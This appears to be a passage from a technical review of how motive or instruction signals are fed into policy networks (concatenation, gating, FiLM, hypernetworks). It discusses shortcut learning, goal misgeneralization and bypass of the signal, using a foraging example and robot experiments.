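Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, reproduced the problem on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two sets of demonstrations, each pairing one camera viewpoint with one instruction. When they swapped the pairing, the robot tended to carry out the task it had seen from that viewpoint in training. Human raters scored this tendency at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both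 viewpoints. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. This is a large change for the same network, though there were few trials.

Variety alone doesn't guarantee this improvement. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in simulation from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, a smaller VLA's success on new pairings dropped to zero. The third object had made the cue less informative, but the extra viewpoints made it more informative. For a forager, adding more kinds of weather to the training data would help only if hunger and thirst both occurred in every kind.

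### The cost to an agent that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning puts a different price on the same mistake. Regret is the difference between the return of the best policy and the return the agent actually gets. If a policy follows a cue that disagrees with the drive in a share $\delta$ of situations, and it acts correctly in the rest, ignoring the drive costs

$$\delta \times (\text{average regret where cue and drive disagree})$$

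Suppose the forager is at the fork with $h = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$, and a meal or a drink restores 0.4. Eating lowers the straight-line drive from 0.943 to 0.640, for a reward of 0.303. Drinking lowers it to 0.806, for a reward of 0.137. The regret of drinking is 0.166, counting only the immediate reward. If a similar mistake happens on 5% of trips, the agent loses an average of about 0.008 per trip, less than 3% of the reward for the right choice. If the wrong choice is fatal and forfeits future rewards worth 30, the average loss is 1.5 per trip, and the agent has a strong incentive to read its drive. An imitator's penalty would be 0.29 bits at the fork in both cases, because its training loss doesn't depend on the consequences of an error.

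Drives may also correct some of this neglect in a way that instructions can't. A thirsty forager that follows the clouds to the food stays thirsty, and is thirstier on the next trip. Its mistakes lead it into states where cue and drive disagree, and the regret in those states grows. Demonstrations by a competent forager would contain few such states. This advantage of learning from reward is an inference from how drives work, and it depends on the agent surviving long enough to learn.

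Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare disagreements between the true goal and a proxy goal can be before an agent learns the wrong one. A proxy goal usually calls for the same behaviour as the true goal. In their simplest environment, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Going to the corner is therefore a proxy goal, and only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish it from the true goal of finding the cheese.

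Their theorem assumes that total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training mazes separate the two goals, some policy that pursues only the proxy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible training return. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can therefore end with that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so the researchers also trained agents with different shares of separating levels. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents in two environments pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels separated the goals. In a third environment, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this.

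The neglected signal here is cheese that the mouse can see, not a drive. The thresholds vary tenfold within one study, so it would be unwise to treat any of them as a safe level for drives. If they did carry over, a cue that is right 95% of the time would be dangerous in two of the three environments.

### When one behaviour serves every motive

How much regret a policy can avoid by using its motive signal depends on whether different motives call for different actions. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about agents that must reach a goal whose location depends on a context variable. An agent that can't see the context must take the same action in the same place, wherever the goal is.

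When the goals overlap, a context-blind agent can head for the area they share and lose at most the steps needed to cross one goal's radius, however many goals there are. When the goals lie far apart in different directions, the agent has to visit them one after another. As the distances grow, its average value falls toward $1/N$ of the optimum for $N$ goals, so it can do arbitrarily badly with enough goals.

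If one fruit relieved hunger and thirst equally, the forager's goals would overlap, and a policy that always went to the fruit would lose little by ignoring its drives. When food and water are in separate places, the goals conflict. If they are $d$ steps apart, the theorem shows that a policy that ignores its drives can achieve at most a share $(1+\gamma^d)/2$ of the best value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 95% at 10 steps and 68% at 100. A forager trained in a small pen, with food and water close together, may therefore gain little by learning to use its drives.

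Beukman and colleagues saw the same contrast in an experiment where the context was physical. The agent had to keep a number near zero, and the context determined how strongly its pushes moved that number. When a given push moved the number in the same direction in every context, an agent without the context did only slightly worse than one that received it by concatenation. The agent without the context failed completely when some contexts reversed the direction.

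In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the context was the pole's length. The agent without the context eventually did about as well as the others, but it needed more than 600,000 training steps to reach an average reward of 400, while most agents with the context needed fewer than 100,000. A signal that isn't needed for good final performance can therefore still speed up learning. A policy might come to use its drives early for this reason, but this experiment doesn't show that it would keep using them.

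### Why distant goals carry less information

Goal-conditioned agents often learn from old recordings through hindsight relabelling. The designer picks a state the agent reached later, labels it as the goal, and trains the policy on the action the agent took. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, proved that the mutual information between the action and such a goal can't increase as the goal moves further into the future. It falls when different paths merge. A robot can move three cubes to their target positions in up to six orders, and the final arrangement doesn't show which cube it moved first. A forager that eats and then drinks ends up as well supplied as one that drinks and then eats, so the goal of being fed and watered doesn't indicate whether to turn towards the food or the water first.

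Their second result concerns how far the policy that training aims for, $\pi^*$, can differ from $\beta$, the average behaviour in the recordings with no goal given:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi^*,\beta)^2\big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q^2]}{8\alpha^2} + I(A;G\mid S)$$

$D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. $\Delta_Q$ is the gap between the highest and lowest $Q$ values among the available actions, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly those values influence the policy. If both terms on the right are small, the target policy must depend very little on the goal.

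Imitation has only the information term. Reinforcement learning also has the value term, but discounting shrinks that too. If reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-step detour reduces the discounted return by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and by less than 0.0001 when it is 500 steps away.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training on distant goals also makes a policy worse at reaching near ones. At test time, a perfect planner broke each task into subgoals a fixed distance away, so the difficulty stayed the same while the training horizon varied. Imitation-trained policies got much worse at reaching these subgoals as the training horizon grew. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, and how much they declined depended on the algorithm. They also measured how much a small change in the goal or in the current state altered the action.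 The goal's share of this sensitivity fell as the training horizon grew, even for nearby goals.

Uninformative goals seem to train the network to give its goal input less weight everywhere. Replacing some goals with unrelated states hurt every algorithm. Distance alone doesn't explain the decline, since some policies stayed strong when training included distant goals but favoured near ones.

A drive describes the agent's current state, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It would be relevant if designers labelled old recordings with a motive inferred from what the agent eventually consumed. The longer they waited for that outcome, the less informative the label would be about the action being labelled.

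### Causes in the network

Some neglect comes from how the network learns. Xing and colleagues analysed a linear model whose weights all start at zero. The first update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between that input and the correct output, so an input with larger values gets a larger update. If hunger and a visual cue always agree, but the cue's values are ten times as large, gradient descent settles on a solution where hunger supplies only 1 part in 101 of the response. Rescaling the hunger input would change that split without any new data. Shuvaev and colleagues took this precaution by giving their motivation inputs a larger variance than position.

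In the linear case, even occasional disagreement between hunger and cue would correct the weights if training ran long enough, but this is not guaranteed in deep networks. Lin and colleagues point out that VLAs often receive ten to a hundred times as many image tokens (units of model input) as instruction tokens, which may add to the imbalance. Decision Transformers can similarly give too little attention to the target return, and gradients can conflict in agents with several objectives. The remedies in *LangForce* and *APT* improve instruction following without new demonstrations, which suggests that the data are not the only cause.

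Wiring can address these imbalances and influence which of two policies that fit the data equally well is learned, but it can't supply evidence missing from the data. A policy that ignores the drive remains optimal or nearly so under all five designs if the cue and the drive never disagree in training, if their disagreements are too rare or affect reward too little to matter, or if one behaviour serves every motive. The same problem arises when relabelled goals carry little information about the next action. These causes lie in the data and the reward, and the remedy is to vary the drive independently of the surroundings in situations where the right action depends on it. Comparisons of wiring designs also need such situations, since without them a design that bypasses the drive could score as well as one that uses it.

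## What does each conditioning design compute, and how can each be bypassed?

Four of the five designs differ in what the motive signal does inside a single layer of the policy network. Once we write out that layer, we can work out what behaviour each design can produce and which weight settings make it ignore the signal. The fifth design, separate value heads, brings the signal in at the output, where the agent compares its actions.

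### One layer, four ways

An ordinary layer takes a list of features $x$, which earlier layers have computed from the agent's observations, and produces $y = Wx + b$, where $W$ is the weight matrix and $b$ is the bias vector. The network then usually applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Concatenation appends the motive signal $m$ to $x$. The columns of $W$ then split into a block $W_x$ that multiplies the features and a block $W_m$ that multiplies the signal:

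$$y = W\begin{bmatrix} x \\ m \end{bmatrix} + b = W_x x + (W_m m + b)$$

The bracket on the right doesn't contain $x$, so the signal only shifts the layer's biases, as Sitzmann, Chan and colleagues point out in *MetaSDF* (2020). A given increase in hunger changes $y$ by the same amount whatever the agent sees.

Gating multiplies each output by a number computed from the signal:

$$y = \sigma(Um + p) \odot (Wx + b)$$

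Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses such a gate to feed a command into an agent. It applies the gate after the nonlinearity, but with ReLU the order makes no difference, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

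FiLM, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) introduced in *FiLM* for answering questions about images, adds a shift and lifts the limits on the scale:

$$y = \gamma(m) \odot (Wx + b) + \beta(m)$$

(This $\gamma$ is a list of scales, not the discount factor.) A negative scale reverses a feature, which a sigmoid gate can't do.

A hypernetwork generates the whole layer from the signal:

$$y = W(m)\,x + b(m)$$

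In the simplest version, the generated weights are a linear function of the signal, $W(m) = W_0 + \sum_k m_k W_k$. *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the general case, and gating and FiLM as restricted forms of it that require less computation.

Concatenation and gating are both special cases of FiLM, which is itself a special case of a hypernetwork. FiLM becomes concatenation if every scale is 1 and the shift is $W_m m$, and it becomes gating if the shift is zero and the scales stay between 0 and 1. Concatenation is not a special case of gating, because a gate can only shrink existing values. FiLM is a hypernetwork that generates $W(m) = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma(m))\,W$ and $b(m) = \gamma(m) \odot b + \beta(m)$, where $\mathrm{diag}$ places the scales on the diagonal of a matrix. A FiLM layer computes the same weighted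 sums of the observation for a hungry forager as for a thirsty one and changes only their size, sign and offset, whereas a full hypernetwork can compute different sums for each.

### The fork as a multiplication problem

Suppose the forager's food and water can swap sides. Let $s = +1$ when the food is on the right and $-1$ when it is on the left. Let $m = +1$ when hunger is the greater need and $-1$ when thirst is. If $+1$ means "turn right", the correct action is the product $m \cdot s$.

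A single linear layer on the concatenated inputs can't learn this. Its score is $w_s s + w_m m + b$, and the forager turns right when the score is positive. The forager should turn right at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, where the scores add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. It should turn left at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, where the scores also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative.

A single unit that multiplies $m$ by $s$ solves the problem. FiLM can do this with $\gamma(m) = m$, and so can a hypernetwork that generates the weight $m$. A single sigmoid gate fails because it is always positive, so it can't reverse the effect of $s$. Two gated units with opposite output weights work, because $\sigma(2m)\,s - \sigma(-2m)\,s = \tanh(m)\,s$, which always has the sign of $m \cdot s$.

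Concatenation also succeeds once it has a hidden layer. Two ReLU units are enough, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-m) - 1 = |s+m| - 1$:

| Food | Greater need | $s$ | $m$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+m)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-m)$ | Score | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | hunger | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | right |
| right | thirst | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | left |
| left | hunger | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | left |
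| left | thirst | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | right |

This works because a shift in a bias can switch a ReLU unit on or off. With concatenation, no single layer multiplies the motive signal by the other inputs, but the nonlinearity has a similar effect.

### What the expressivity theorems prove

Several theorems nevertheless show an advantage for multiplication. Jayakumar and colleagues proved that replacing every linear layer in a ReLU network with a multiplicative layer lets the network represent everything it could before and some functions it couldn't. Their example is $x^2$, which a multiplicative layer computes exactly when $x$ is both of its inputs, while a ReLU network can only produce functions made of straight pieces. They add that the result means little in itself, since an exotic activation function would also let the network represent more functions. Ordinary networks can already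 approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, so multiplicative layers change what a network can represent exactly, how many parameters it needs and how easily it learns.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning agents. Its motivating case is a machine whose controls may be reversed, so the same command has the opposite effect. The right action is the usual one multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$, as at the fork. The signal is a physical property that the agent infers from recent experience.

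Their design inserts an adapter, a small module whose weights come from a hypernetwork, and adds the adapter's output to its input features. To show that this design can compute $s \cdot m$ exactly, they start with the features $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, and the hypernetwork generates the weights $m-1$ and $-(m+1)$. After the addition, the features are $m\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $-m\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, which sum to $m \cdot s$. A ReLU network on the concatenation can't compute this product exactly, because its output is piecewise linear. Its mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial s\,\partial m$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, whereas that of $s \cdot m$ is 1. A corollary extends the result to a family of functions in which the signal multiplies the features.

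The theorem requires exact equality, a finite ReLU network, and continuous ranges for both $s$ and $m$. The forager at the fork doesn't meet the last condition, because its $s$ is always $+1$ or $-1$. For those two values, $|s+m| - 1$ equals $m \cdot s$ for every $m$ between $-1$ and $1$. Two ReLU units can therefore compute the product exactly, even if $m$ is the difference between hunger and thirst and varies smoothly.

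If the layout also varies smoothly, four ReLU units can compute $\tfrac{1}{2}(|s+m| - |s-m|)$. This differs from the product but always has the same sign, which is all the forager needs to choose a side. The theorem may matter more for a critic, which has to predict the size of future reward, though an approximation can be enough there too. Benad and colleagues note that concatenation can approximate such switching, but they argue, without a formal proof, that it needs more parameters and is more sensitive to noise in the signal.

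Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, allow approximation and count parameters instead. They study how large the main network must be to approximate any function with bounded values and first derivatives to within an error $\varepsilon$, when the observation has $d_x$ dimensions and the signal has $d_m$. If a hypernetwork sets all the main network's weights, on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d_x}$ parameters in the main network are enough. If the main network instead receives an encoding of the signal by concatenation, it needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-\min(d_x+d_m,\,2d_x)}$.

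With two observed quantities, two drives and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 parameters against 10,000, ignoring constant factors. With one drive, it is 100 against 1,000. The advantage grows with the dimension of the signal, so an agent with a couple of drives probably has less to gain than a robot that takes long written instructions.

This comparison leaves out the network that generates the weights, which can be as large as necessary. Another of their theorems shows that if suitable weights depend smoothly on the signal through a limited number of features, the hypernetwork needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d_m} + \varepsilon^{-d_x}$ parameters in total, or about 200 in the example with two drives. The proofs also assume that the encoder's output can't change arbitrarily fast, that the best approximation is unique, and that the activation function meets conditions that the hyperbolic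 tangent satisfies but the sigmoid doesn't. They show that a compact solution exists but, as Galanti and Wolf acknowledge, not that gradient descent will find it.

### What is easy to learn

Jayakumar and colleagues measured learning more directly. They trained networks with one hidden layer on simple functions of two lists of numbers and recorded how many parameters each network needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.1. For gating and dot products (multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results), the parameter count seemed to grow exponentially with input size in ordinary networks but only quadratically in multiplicative ones. The ordinary network was better for plain addition.

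The exponential growth probably comes more from difficulty in training than from a limit on what the network can represent. Since $xz = \tfrac{1}{4}\big((x+z)^2 - (x-z)^2\big)$, a dot product is a weighted sum of squares of sums and differences, and one hidden layer can approximate each square with a modest number of ReLU units. A reasonably small solution therefore exists, but training apparently didn't reach it in 6,000 steps.

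For the forager, we can calculate what gradient descent learns first. Take a score

$$f = w_s s + w_m m + b + v\,(m \cdot s)$$

with all weights at zero, and train it to match the correct action $a = m \cdot s$ under squared error. As in the linear model of Xing and colleagues, the first update to each weight is proportional to the average product of its input with $a$. Suppose food is equally often on either side, regardless of need, and hunger is the greater need on 80% of trips.

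| Input | Average product with the correct action |
|---|---|
| Layout $s$ | 0.6 |
| Motive $m$ | 0 |
| Constant (the bias $b$) | 0 |
| Product $m \cdot s$ | 1 |

Without the product term, the model first learns to walk to the food regardless of its drives. That policy is right 80% of the time, and the motive input receives no update. With the product term, the weight that makes behaviour depend on the drive grows fastest. A concatenated network with hidden layers can still learn this dependence, because units that happen to add $s$ and $m$ capture part of the product, but it has to build the multiplication from those units.

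This advantage also depends on the size of the signal. If $m$ were $\pm 0.1$ instead of $\pm 1$, the product's average would fall to 0.1, below the 0.6 for layout. Multiplicative designs therefore need the drive to be scaled sensibly, just as concatenation does.

### How each design can ignore the signal

An easy route to using the signal doesn't close the route to ignoring it. Each design has a setting that turns it into an ordinary layer. Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, provide a convenient way to see this. They collect all the weights and biases of the main network in one list $\theta$ and write it as

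$$\theta(m) = \theta_0 + Vm$$

where $\theta_0$ is shared by all contexts and $V$ determines how the signal changes it. They show that concatenation and FiLM both fit this form, with most rows of $V$ fixed at zero. When all of $V$ is zero, the generated weights are constant and the signal has no effect.

The table gives the corresponding setting for each design. The last column gives the number of parameters that the signal adds to a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, which has 10,100 of its own. These counts are for four drives, with a single linear layer computing the scales, shifts and weights (followed by a sigmoid for gating).

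| Design | What the signal sets | Bypass setting | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | biases | $W_m = 0$ | 400 |
| Gating | scales between 0 and 1 | $U = 0$, so every gate stays at $\sigma(p)$ | 500 |
| FiLM | scales and shifts | $\gamma$ and $\beta$ constant | 1,000 |
| Hypernetwork | all weights and biases | $V = 0$, so the weights stay at $\theta_0$ | 40,400 |

Greater expressive power therefore doesn't protect against bypass. A hypernetwork can represent every policy that concatenation can, including those that ignore the drive. Training methods that favour small weights may even encourage bypass, since setting the weights on the signal to zero removes its influence. Kirchmeyer and colleagues penalize the size of $Vm$ so that their model needs only a small adjustment for each new physical system. Their model needs the signal to predict the data well, but in a forager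 whose surroundings already reveal its needs, the same penalty would favour weights that don't change with the drive.

A gate can also be nearly bypassed. If its input rises from 5 to 6 as hunger goes from 0 to 1, its output rises only from 0.993 to 0.998. Such a gate recovers slowly because the gradient that reaches its weights is about 38 times smaller at an input of 5 than at an input of 0.

When a design has two routes for the signal, training can leave one nearly unused, even if that route could carry the signal almost as well alone. Perez and colleagues tested this in their image question-answering network, where the signal is the question. They replaced each shift $\beta$ in the trained network with its average over the training set, which removes any information about the question from the shifts. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 percentage point, compared with 65.4 points when they did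 the same to the scales $\gamma$. But when they trained a new network with all scales fixed at 1, so that only the shifts could carry the question, its accuracy was only 1.5 points below the full model's.

The settings in the table are only the simplest ways to lose the signal. The signal can also affect a layer without reaching the action. For example, if two hidden units both respond to hunger and the next layer subtracts one from the other, their responses can cancel.

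### A gate with no learned generator

To keep training from bypassing the drive by setting the generator's weights to zero, the designer could remove the generator and multiply the network's features or action scores directly by the drive level. Training then can't turn the gate off, but the gate's effect can still disappear in at least three ways.

The first is that multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. If the scores for food and water are 1 and 2, multiplying both by a hunger of 0.1 or 0.9 leaves water on top, so an agent that picks the highest score goes to the water at both levels. Many agents instead choose at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Such an agent would go to the water with probability 0.52 at a hunger of 0.1 and 0.71 at 0.9, so greater hunger makes it less likely to go to the food.

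Moving the gate to an earlier layer doesn't necessarily help. If the later layers use ReLU and have no biases, multiplying their input by a positive number multiplies their output by the same number, so the ranking of actions is again unchanged. Biases break this proportionality, which lets the policy respond to hunger but also lets it choose an action without the gated features.

Layer normalization, a common component that stabilizes training, can remove the factor before it reaches the output. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the features and divides by their standard deviation $\tau$. For any $m > 0$,

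$$\frac{mx - m\mu}{m\tau} = \frac{x - \mu}{\tau}$$

Normalization turns both $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(0.5, 1, 1.5)$ into $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, often 0.00001, to avoid dividing by zero, and this lets a little of the hunger signal through. Multiplying $(1, 2, 3)$ by a hunger level of 0.01 shrinks the normalized result by about 7%, while a level of 0.1 shrinks it by less than 0.1%. A change of *sign* survives normalization, so the $\pm 1$ signal at the fork would pass through, but a hunger level between 0 and 1 would be lost.

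The designer can avoid this by placing the gate after the normalization or by scaling different features by different amounts. Perez and colleagues put their FiLM layers directly after a normalization step, although moving them elsewhere made little difference in their network, which used batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales each feature using statistics from many examples, so it doesn't cancel a scale that differs between examples.

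Normalizing the drives themselves causes a related loss. Rescaling hunger and thirst to sum to 1 makes levels of 0.8 and 0.4 identical to levels of 0.2 and 0.1. The policy's input still shows which need is greater, but not how urgent it is.

The third problem is a path around the gate. Many networks contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer is gated, the result is $x + m\,g(x)$, and the first term doesn't depend on the drive. Suppose the ungated path favours the left by 2 points and the gated path can shift the balance by at most 1.5. The forager then goes left at every drive level, even though its internal activity changes with hunger and a probe would detect the change.

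The adapter of Benad and colleagues has such a path, a skip connection. In their proof, the generated weights are $m-1$ and $-(m+1)$ instead of $m$ and $-m$ because the adapter has to cancel the copy of the features that the skip connection carries. If the adapter outputs zero, the features pass through unchanged and the conditioning is completely bypassed. Their training procedure gives some protection because only predicting the environment's dynamics trains the hypernetwork, so the reward can't push the generated weights towards a constant. But the rest of the policy still learns from reward and could come to rely on features that the adapter barely changes.

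In Perez and colleagues' network, removing skip connections lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.0%, one of the larger drops among the changes they tried.

### What would exclude bypass by construction

A design rules out bypass for certain only if the action depends on the motive whatever the weights are. The forager can meet this condition if its score is $m \cdot G(s)$, where $m$ is the motive ($\pm 1$) and $G$ is any learned function, with no bias and no other path to the output. Reversing the motive then always reverses the turn, as long as $G(s)$ isn't zero.

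With this design, the forager can no longer ignore its motive when it should. If the water has dried up, going to the food is right under both motives, but this policy must turn away from the food under one of them. When the motives are equally common, it errs half the time at such forks. It would err just as often on the path leading up to the fork, where the correct step is always the same. If one step in 50 is a fork, at least 49% of all its steps would be wrong.

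Any less rigid design that lets training decide, separately for each situation, whether the policy follows the drive can also produce a policy that ignores the drive in every situation. Preventing this requires restricting that choice, and designers can't do so without harming performance unless they know in advance where the drive should matter.

A designer who knows this can build in a fixed rule that compares hunger with thirst and hands control to one of two learned policies, one for finding food and one for finding water. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of arrangement for agents with a fixed list of goals, where the goal selects which policy to run. Training can't disconnect the rule, but it could still make the two policies alike, so the designer also has to train each one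 on its own resource.

The fixed rule also has drawbacks. A forager with a hunger of 0.55 and a thirst of 0.50 would walk past a nearby pond to reach food 100 steps away, unless the designer included distance in the rule. Separate policies also share less of what they learn. Jayakumar and colleagues note that when a network has a separate output for each of $K$ tasks, each output receives only $1/K$ of the updates.

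Separate value heads are a less strict version of the same idea if the agent sums their predictions using the current drive levels, $h$ and $t$, as fixed weights. This design still fails if the heads for food and water learn the same predictions $Q$. The total is then $hQ + tQ = (h+t)Q$, so the drives are again a common factor and don't change the best action.

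## Do gating and feature-wise modulation keep policies responsive?

A policy can learn to bypass its motive signal under any practical design, so only experiments can show which designs tend to avoid this in training. In the most striking result, a two-armed robot usually chose the object named in its instruction when FiLM fed the instruction into its image encoders, but chose at chance level when the instruction entered only by concatenation.

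### A robot that ignored its instructions

OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models in Grant and colleagues' empty-instruction tests, is an adaptation of OpenVLA, a VLA with about 7 billion parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) trained it for ALOHA, a robot with two arms and three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist.

They used four tasks. Two of them, folding shorts and folding a shirt (10 trials each), don't require the robot to understand the instruction. In the other two, the instruction names one of three targets. The robot had to scoop raisins, pretzels, or almonds with green M&Ms into a bowl (45 demonstrations, 12 trials), or put a green pepper, a red pepper, or yellow corn into a pot (300 demonstrations, 24 trials). The trials cycled through the three targets from the same starting arrangement, so the instruction was nearly the only thing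 that differed between targets.

The table shows how often each policy went for the correct target, calculated from the average scores. ACT and Diffusion Policy are smaller policies trained from scratch, and π0 and RDT-1B are other VLAs.

| Policy | Scooping | Pot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT with FiLM | 12 of 12 | 19 of 24 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without FiLM | 4 of 12 | 8 of 24 |
| π0 | 12 of 12 | 13 of 24 |
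| RDT-1B | 9 of 12 | 14 of 24 |
| Diffusion Policy | 11 of 12 | 9 of 24 |
| ACT (with FiLM) | 11 of 12 | 8 of 24 |

Without FiLM, OpenVLA-OFT chose the correct target 33% of the time in both tasks, which is what a robot would score if it always went for the same target. It could still do the parts that don't depend on the instruction, moving the bowl in all 12 trials of the scooping task and picking up the spoon in 11. The instruction was still among its inputs, as tokens alongside the image tokens, so this is a clear case of bypass.

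Kim and colleagues suspect accidental correlations in the camera images. They also point out that the instruction may matter only at certain moments, such as when the robot has picked up the spoon and has to choose a container. A scooping episode lasts 900 time steps and the policy predicts 25 steps at once, so perhaps one or two of its 36 predictions involve that choice. Similarly, the forager's drives matter only at the fork. The team collected 300 demonstrations for the pot task because they first hoped that more data would improve instruction following, but it didn't solve the problem.

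The gap between the two versions is too large to be luck in the trials. But the comparison doesn't include repeated training runs, and FiLM raised the number of trainable parameters from 397 million to 853 million. I would be surprised if size alone explained a fall to chance performance, but the experiment can't rule it out.

### Scaling features instead of places

The way FiLM enters an image encoder turned out to matter. OpenVLA's encoders cut each image into 256 patches and describe each patch with a long list of numbers, one per hidden unit. Let $F_{pd}$ be the value of unit $d$ for patch $p$. The version that worked gives each unit its own scale and shift and applies them to every patch:

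$$\hat F_{pd} = (1+\gamma_d)\,F_{pd} + \beta_d$$

The scales and shifts come from the average of the instruction's word embeddings. Each block of both image encoders has its own generator for these values, which start near zero so that training begins with the pretrained features almost intact. The more obvious alternative modulates each patch separately, using $\gamma_p$ and $\beta_p$ instead of $\gamma_d$ and $\beta_d$. Kim and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this led to poor instruction following. They note that the successful version is closer to FiLM in convolutional networks, where one scale applies to a whole feature map.

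At least two things could explain the difference. One is that a scale for each patch strengthens whatever is in a particular place, while a scale for each unit strengthens a kind of content wherever it appears. If hunger strengthened the left half of the forager's view, it would help only while the food stayed on the left, but if it strengthened the units that respond to food, it would still help after the food and water swapped sides.

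The other reason is that layer normalization cancels any positive scale or shift that all the units of a patch share. Kim and colleagues inserted FiLM just before the feed-forward layer, where transformers commonly normalize each patch. A patch-wise signal would then reach later layers mainly through the skip connection.

### Where FiLM made little difference

On LIBERO, the same model followed instructions well without FiLM. A single policy trained on all four task sets succeeded in 96.8% of trials without it and 97.0% with it. Even on LIBERO Goal, where the task can't be inferred from the scene, the policy succeeded in 96.1% of trials without FiLM and 98.2% with it. On a real one-armed robot, a version without FiLM scored 90 and 75 out of 100 on two tasks that required it to tell objects apart by name.

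Kim and colleagues leave the cause of this discrepancy open. A wrist camera can't be the whole explanation, because the LIBERO policies had one too. Kim and colleagues mention that OpenVLA's pretraining data included no two-armed robots, and that the model already followed instructions on the one-armed robot before they adapted it. FiLM may therefore matter most when fine-tuning has to build the link from signal to movement almost from scratch, as it would for a newly added hunger input.

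FiLM is not sufficient either. ACT received its instructions through FiLM and still performed at chance in the pot task. π0, trained with its standard recipe, made no wrong choices in the scooping task.

The gap is even smaller in small networks with a simple signal. Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza (2022), in *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics*, used reinforcement learning to train racing drones to obey a thrust limit that a user can change in flight. Compared with those of policies trained for a single limit, lap times were on average 2.63% longer with concatenation, 2.80% longer with plain FiLM, and 0.54% longer with the two combined. With every design, the drones adjusted their speed to the limit over most of the range, but at the lowest setting only the two FiLM versions that took the limit as a continuous number finished a lap without crashing.

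The combined design's advantage is less certain than it looks, because each of those figures comes from the best of three training runs. In a separate test of network size, three runs of the combined design at the size Bauersfeld and colleagues eventually chose averaged 2.09%. The choice of run may therefore matter nearly as much as the choice of design. Concatenation didn't lead to bypass here, which is the more useful finding for drives. The reward function penalized the drone for exceeding its limit, so a policy that ignored the signal would have earned less reward.

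*Ask Before You Act* (Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from FiLM. The agent explores a grid of rooms and can ask an all-knowing program yes-or-no questions. The signal is the question and its answer, so it carries facts about the world rather than a motive. The agent trained in two rooms and was tested in four, once with true answers and once with random ones.

| Agent | True answers | Random answers |
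|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.711 | 0.565 |
| FiLM | 0.504 | 0.258 |
| No questions | 0.202 | n/a |

Murphy and colleagues suggest that their grid worlds are visually too simple for FiLM to help. The FiLM agent lost more reward when the answers became random (0.246 versus 0.146), which might mean it depended on them more, but the difference could easily be chance, given only seven runs per design and standard deviations as high as 0.33. The FiLM network also had five extra convolutional blocks, so the two designs differed in more than their conditioning.

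With random answers, the concatenation agent still kept about 70% of its advantage over the agent that couldn't ask. Most of that advantage must have come from something other than using the answers, perhaps from the extra training signal that asking questions provided.

### When attention starves the signal

The Decision Transformer's shrinking target is a closer parallel to a drive than an instruction is. What is left of the target at each step, the return-to-go, enters the network as one token in a sequence of returns, states and actions. The network predicts the next action from the output at the current state's token. Self-attention computes that output as a weighted average of the tokens so far:

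$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is the content of token $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to the state tokens leaves less for the return tokens. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* examines the first attention layer of a model trained to control a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and finds that return tokens get very little weight. The skip connection around that layer doesn't help, because it carries the state and not the return.

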